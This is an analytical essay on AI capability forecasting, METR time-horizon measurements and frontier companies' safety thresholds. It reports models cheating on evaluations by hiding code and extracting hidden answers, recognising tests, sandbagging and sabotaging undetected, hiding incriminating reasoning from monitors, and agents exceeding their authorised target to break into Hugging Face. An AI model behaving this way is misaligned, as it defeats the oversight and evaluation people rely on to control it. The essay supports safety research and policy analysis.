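On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. By February, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought that forecast was "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours instead, as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* explains.

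The November estimate of about a working week is close to the top of Cotra's January range. The January median was too low, but the range was better than it looked in February. The revised guess may be too high. METR's November tasks differ from those Cotra was forecasting, so neither forecast can be scored exactly. Cotra changed a year-long forecast by a factor of four because of one very uncertain measurement, which shows how hard it is to plan around the newest result.

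In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) made a fairly accurate forecast over a shorter period. He compared the time horizons of 19 models with their combined scores on other tests, and used the relationship to predict a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had measured it. METR later estimated 17.4 hours. But Donahue already had the model's other test scores, so this was partly a way to fill in a missing measurement, which is easier than predicting the time horizon of a model that nobody has trained yet.

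Other forecasts were too aggressive. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development within a few years. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the scenario's accelerating curve required a horizon of about four hours by the end of that year and doubted that any model would reach it. The commenter was right, since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 66 minutes on METR's current figures.

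*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, in Naam's figures, the length of real work task that AI can complete with 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, and those from AI 2027 were more than 100 times longer. OpenAI has said that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

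This is a strong objection to using benchmark horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. But the objection is weaker for hacking, where the attacker can check whether a break-in worked. A model could be worse at ordinary jobs than its benchmark scores suggest and still be about as good at hacking as they suggest.

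METR's newer tasks support this distinction. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to support a trend, so nobody can yet forecast when AI will have the judgement that a long conflict with people would require.

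The trend could also change if AI speeds up AI research. METR examined this from inside the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz notes that this puts research progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. That scenario had, however, overestimated how fast time horizons would grow.

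Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for this acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Forecasters also disagree about what follows from the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, the forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) agrees that AI is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. But he thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

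### Too few long tasks

METR's January 2026 tests included 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimated times for the others. Only five of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The leading models could already do many of the longest tasks. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model fails very few tasks, METR has little evidence of where its limits are, so a small change in the results can shift the estimate a lot.

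The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR added, removed and corrected tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said the organization needed much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing five people on one 100-hour task would take 500 hours of skilled work, or about three months of full-time work for one person. METR's November tests include longer tasks, but most of the human times are estimates. An estimator who consistently guesses twice the true time will double the model's apparent horizon.

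Cotra also doubts that the concept works for very long projects. One person has to fix a small bug from start to finish, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project usually contains parts that several people can do at once. If most large projects are like this, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing them up. Cotra doesn't expect this to work fully, since splitting up a six-month project well might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests instead measuring how long a large human team would need. That might be a better guide to what groups of agents can do, since the agents in the July attack passed unfinished work to one another.

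### Models that cheat

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June but couldn't produce an estimate it trusted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about METR's secret scoring tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

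The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes measures how easily the model can exploit the test. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. With a four-month doubling time, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

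Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but it used the trend to interpret a measurement that is supposed to test the trend. If a model really did jump ahead while cheating heavily, the same reasoning could lead testers to miss the jump.

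Cheating is also a warning sign, because a model that finds hidden answers in a test is using some of the skills an intruder needs. A company deciding whether an agent can write good software would count those attempts as failures, but someone worried about the agent escaping a sandbox would count some of them as closer to successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol isn't the only model with this problem. According to Metavert, METR's risk report on early 2026 found that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

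### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and display considerable situational awareness. This weakens the assumption that a test shows what the model will do elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour to mislead anyone.

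METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learnt to evade detection.

The reassurance held up for only about two weeks after METR published its report on 26 June. OpenAI's test agents then broke into Hugging Face without the company noticing. METR had been right that the model tended to cheat and hide it, but it had seen only what OpenAI shared. It acknowledged that outsiders can't check whether models are evading a company's monitoring without deep access to the company's systems.

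Good results have also become harder to interpret. After the July attack, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This could be a large improvement in the model's behaviour, or GPT-6 Astra might have recognised a test modelled on such a well-known incident. The published percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. Even if a model doesn't recognise the test and passes *n* independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 such runs, that is 1%, or 100 agents in a group of 10,000. In July, a single agent's message board drew in hundreds of other agents.

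Researchers could compare how often the same model exceeds its authority in tests and in closely monitored real work of similar difficulty. If the rate were much higher in real work, the test result would be misleading. The researchers would also have to vary the instructions, because METR thinks the wording of a task and the software around the model affect how often it cheats.

### Measurements come late

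METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and it doesn't test every model. When it last updated its public page in May, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

Companies also have better models internally than the ones they release. Metavert reports that METR, in its study of early 2026, put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at about 1.5 hours and that of the best internal models at probably three to four hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the internal models were about four to six months ahead. A government that relies on tests of public models will therefore learn about a dangerous ability months after it appears.

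### Ability, dangerous skills and behaviour

How useful a forecast of AI progress is for predicting danger depends on whether it is about average ability, one harmful skill, or how likely a model is to misuse that skill, but people often treat any such forecast as a forecast of danger. Forecasters have done best with average ability, which tends to rise fairly steadily because a surprise on one test makes little difference to an average of many. METR's doubling time and Donahue's estimate both benefited from this kind of regularity, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

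An average score can still be a poor guide to usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of overall capability.

A single skill is harder to predict. Lee breaks down the same index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra came first overall with a score of 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164.

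Hacking is a more dramatic example. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only four points apart on the index, but Sol failed every attempt to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished. When an attack has many steps, a gradual improvement at each step can cause a sudden jump in how often the whole attack succeeds. If a model completes each step of a 30-step attack 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 74% of the time.

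People who expected hacking to be among the first dangerous skills were right, but they were much less accurate about when it would arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Forecasters would do better to track models' success rates at each stage of an attack, since those rates can rise for months before any model completes a whole attack. There isn't a comparable record for biology.

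Forecasts of how models will behave have the weakest record. METR focused on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. That may have been true of a catastrophe, but the July attack also depended on the agents' willingness to exceed their instructions. This willingness doesn't change predictably as models become more capable. On OpenAI's test, it fell from 48% to zero between one model and a more capable successor, and another change in training could raise it again. A company can measure it in a finished model but has no trend like METR's for predicting how the next one will behave.

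## How companies set danger thresholds and what happens when one is crossed

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them, and capability thresholds are the main way AI companies have tried to ensure in advance that someone will. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development.

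### How a threshold is meant to work

Companies start with a disaster they want to prevent and work out which abilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Companies then choose tests for those abilities, set a warning level somewhat below the dangerous one, and decide what they will do if a model reaches either.

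The lower level has to be far enough below the danger point to allow for any progress made before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls this lower level an "alert threshold". OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Suppose a company tests its models every three months, and a score of 80% on a hacking test marks the danger point. To allow for a 49-point rise between tests, the company would have to set its alert threshold at 31%, and many harmless models would set it off.

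Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold safety margin, measured by how far a model could be scaled up between tests. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

### The three frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's framework as it stood when a model first crossed its top hacking threshold, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, and the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

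| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make catastrophic weapons. A separate threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed for new weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
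| Hacking | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does far more against well-protected systems, as described below | No threshold | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale |
| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates the research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has probably helped double the pace of AI progress | Has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A separate threshold covers automating any Google team that improves AI |

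None of these thresholds depends on AGI. A model could cross OpenAI's hacking threshold even if it could not do unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. The companies therefore already accept the central claim of the argument from skill, that danger can come before generality. Their policies are only weak evidence for this claim, since the companies may have chosen to set thresholds for separate skills partly because these are much easier to test than generality. The thresholds for AI research come closest to requiring general ability, because replacing a whole research team takes judgement and planning as well as coding.

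Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have thresholds for models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on stealth and situational awareness. Anthropic's covers systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that have only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic's threshold closely resembles the argument from ceded control, because whether a model crosses it could depend on the job the model is given.

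Anthropic's policy has no threshold that a model could cross through hacking skill alone. This is surprising because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over one of AISI's simulated companies. Anthropic notes that the policy is only one part of its approach to safety.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what they should be. Google DeepMind releases a model that has crossed a threshold only if an internal review accepts the remaining risk, but for hacking and biology it doesn't require this approval before using the model internally. Anthropic lists both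 what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't promise to meet the industry standard if other companies don't.

### What the companies have loosened and tightened

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It replaced that commitment with a weaker one in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold in two situations: if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

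Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the policy change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right, but Anthropic could have foreseen this competition just as easily when it made the original promise, and a commitment to pause is most useful when a company has much to lose by pausing.

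OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk". The new framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, although both Vermeer and the Singapore Consensus list it among the skills relevant to loss of control.

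Other changes have made the policies stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added two lower thresholds, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for stealth, that cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm. It also raised its security standard against insiders. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand that outsiders review a report.

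### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One good demonstration can prove that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-protected browser. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers might have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model might have done badly on purpose. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests.

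This is why developers have applied safeguards without proof of danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices.

The two possible mistakes have very different costs. If safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* from a model that had crossed the threshold, they are worth having when the probability *p* that it has crossed satisfies

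*p* > *C* / *L*.

If safeguards cost $20 million and the possible loss is $2 billion, a 1% chance of that loss would be enough to justify them. This calculation assumes that the safeguards work, and it leaves out less obvious drawbacks, such as refusing to help an honest vaccine researcher.

Companies may soon find that they cannot rule out a crossing for every new model, and the threshold would then no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

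Anthropic has since redefined that threshold, partly in terms of doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold (9²) improvement, or two years' progress in one. In October, METR estimated a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, but the range includes values below and above a doubling, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether a company has reached this threshold.

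### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI gave its own model GPT-6 Astra its top danger rating for hacking, Critical. A model gets this rating if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

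OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. It had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests, that it couldn't rule out that rating. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had confirmed the ability.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating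 system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, because a working attack is hard to fake. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have interpreted its first condition cautiously. AISI's later tests are more directly relevant to the second condition, since both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network without human help. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical too.

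OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it announced in August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It paused the internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement and two days after confirming the rating.

OpenAI had promised to halt further development until adequate safeguards existed, and it can reasonably say that this allowed work meeting its stricter requirements to continue. But it defined many of those requirements in the weeks after the July attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still planning the update in mid-August. A promise to halt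 is fairly weak if the company can write the standard at the last minute and then decide that it has met it.

### The safeguards on Astra

The internal safeguards include stronger isolation, encrypted copies of the model, and monitoring of its reasoning and actions. Astra-class models must also pass an alignment test before staff can use them. When customers use the model, software can stop actions that appear unauthorised. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

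OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer about 59% of the time:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts aren't independent and would still face the other safeguards, which is why OpenAI needs several layers.

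One of those layers, monitoring, has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

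In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if its behaviour hadn't changed.

### The training pause and the call for coordination

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

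OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, but later said the two-week pause followed the attack. So the company may well have paused even without thresholds. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and monitor more of its training. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Two weeks is long enough to repair some systems but too short to slow overall progress much. If the time horizon of OpenAI's models doubles every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave it about 8% shorter than it would otherwise be. The new monitoring could have a more lasting effect, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it.

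OpenAI called this "pacing", echoing the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July. Forlini reports that several leading safety experts signed the letter after the attack, and that it called on countries, implicitly the United States and China, to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating across laboratories and countries.

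A company that pauses alone does only a small part of what the letter asked for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, in the same month, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A coordinated pause could address Anthropic's objection to pausing while its competitors continue, but each company would need a reliable way to check that the others had stopped.

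### Who decides, and who can rewrite the rules

The most common criticism is that companies judge themselves. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises on whether a model is safe enough, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, but they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher's review, criticizes Google DeepMind for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

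The companies mainly reply that they let outsiders check their work. Anthropic promises an independent review if a model crosses its AI research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. It also commissions a review of its procedures about once a year. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. These checks can expose bad reasoning, and the assessors now working inside both companies may expose more, but none of them can overrule the company.

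Astra is some evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI gave its own model the worst possible rating, announced the problem within a day and delayed a valuable product. It would be even more reassuring if a company kept a model off the market for many months because it couldn't make the model safe.

Critics also complain that companies can rewrite a policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. OpenAI announced a rewrite less than two weeks after saying it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's existing document dates from 2023.

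The companies answer that they wrote the early versions before anyone knew what such models would be like, and that a policy has to change as they learn. That is fair, and several revisions have been improvements. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes and needs its board's approval to make them. But a company that can revise its thresholds after seeing a model's results can always avoid crossing one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but doesn't set the thresholds. A waiting period before looser rules take effect would make last-minute changes harder while still letting companies tighten their rules immediately.

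### Use inside the company comes first

A test before release is too late to prevent harm during internal use. In the July attack, the main model was never meant for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, not Critical. The attack fell far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the thresholds didn't fail by that standard, but they didn't prevent a company from losing control of its agents.

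OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem. In its 2025 framework, it warned that a model with High hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI therefore required safeguards for large-scale internal use. The framework doesn't make clear whether that includes a test with tens of thousands of agents, though such a test can pose the same danger.

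OpenAI introduced an alignment test before internal use in direct response to this criticism. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. This helps the public, but the analysis may come too late to prevent an accident. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after setting up a new message board.

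Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop employees misusing its models for hacking or biological attacks. Those measures do nothing about an agent that misbehaves on its own. For that, the company relies on its threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which leads to periodic assessments that include high-risk internal use. The GovAI review calls this threshold vaguely defined and says it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

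### Groups of agents

None of the three frameworks has a threshold for what many agents can do together. The July attack showed why that matters, and Google DeepMind's own researchers have recommended tracking what groups of agents can do.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises OpenAI for covering only specific, named dangers that it can measure. This approach can miss, for example, how agents behave in groups. OpenAI can test one agent on a fixed set of hacking tasks, but a group's abilities depend on how many agents there are, how long they run and whether they can find a way to communicate.

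The AI research thresholds avoid some of this difficulty because they are based on results. A thousand agents that together doubled the pace of AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold even if no single agent could replace a researcher. Google DeepMind likewise expects any acceleration to come from systems of models working together.

For hacking, OpenAI relies on safeguards that apply to groups of agents as well as single agents, such as isolating test environments so that one break-in doesn't give access to the whole network. These safeguards may be the best protection available, but they don't measure when a group has become more dangerous. To find out, OpenAI could have one, ten and a hundred copies of a model attempt the same attack in a sealed network, with and without a way to communicate, and set a threshold for the group's success as well as for a single copy's.
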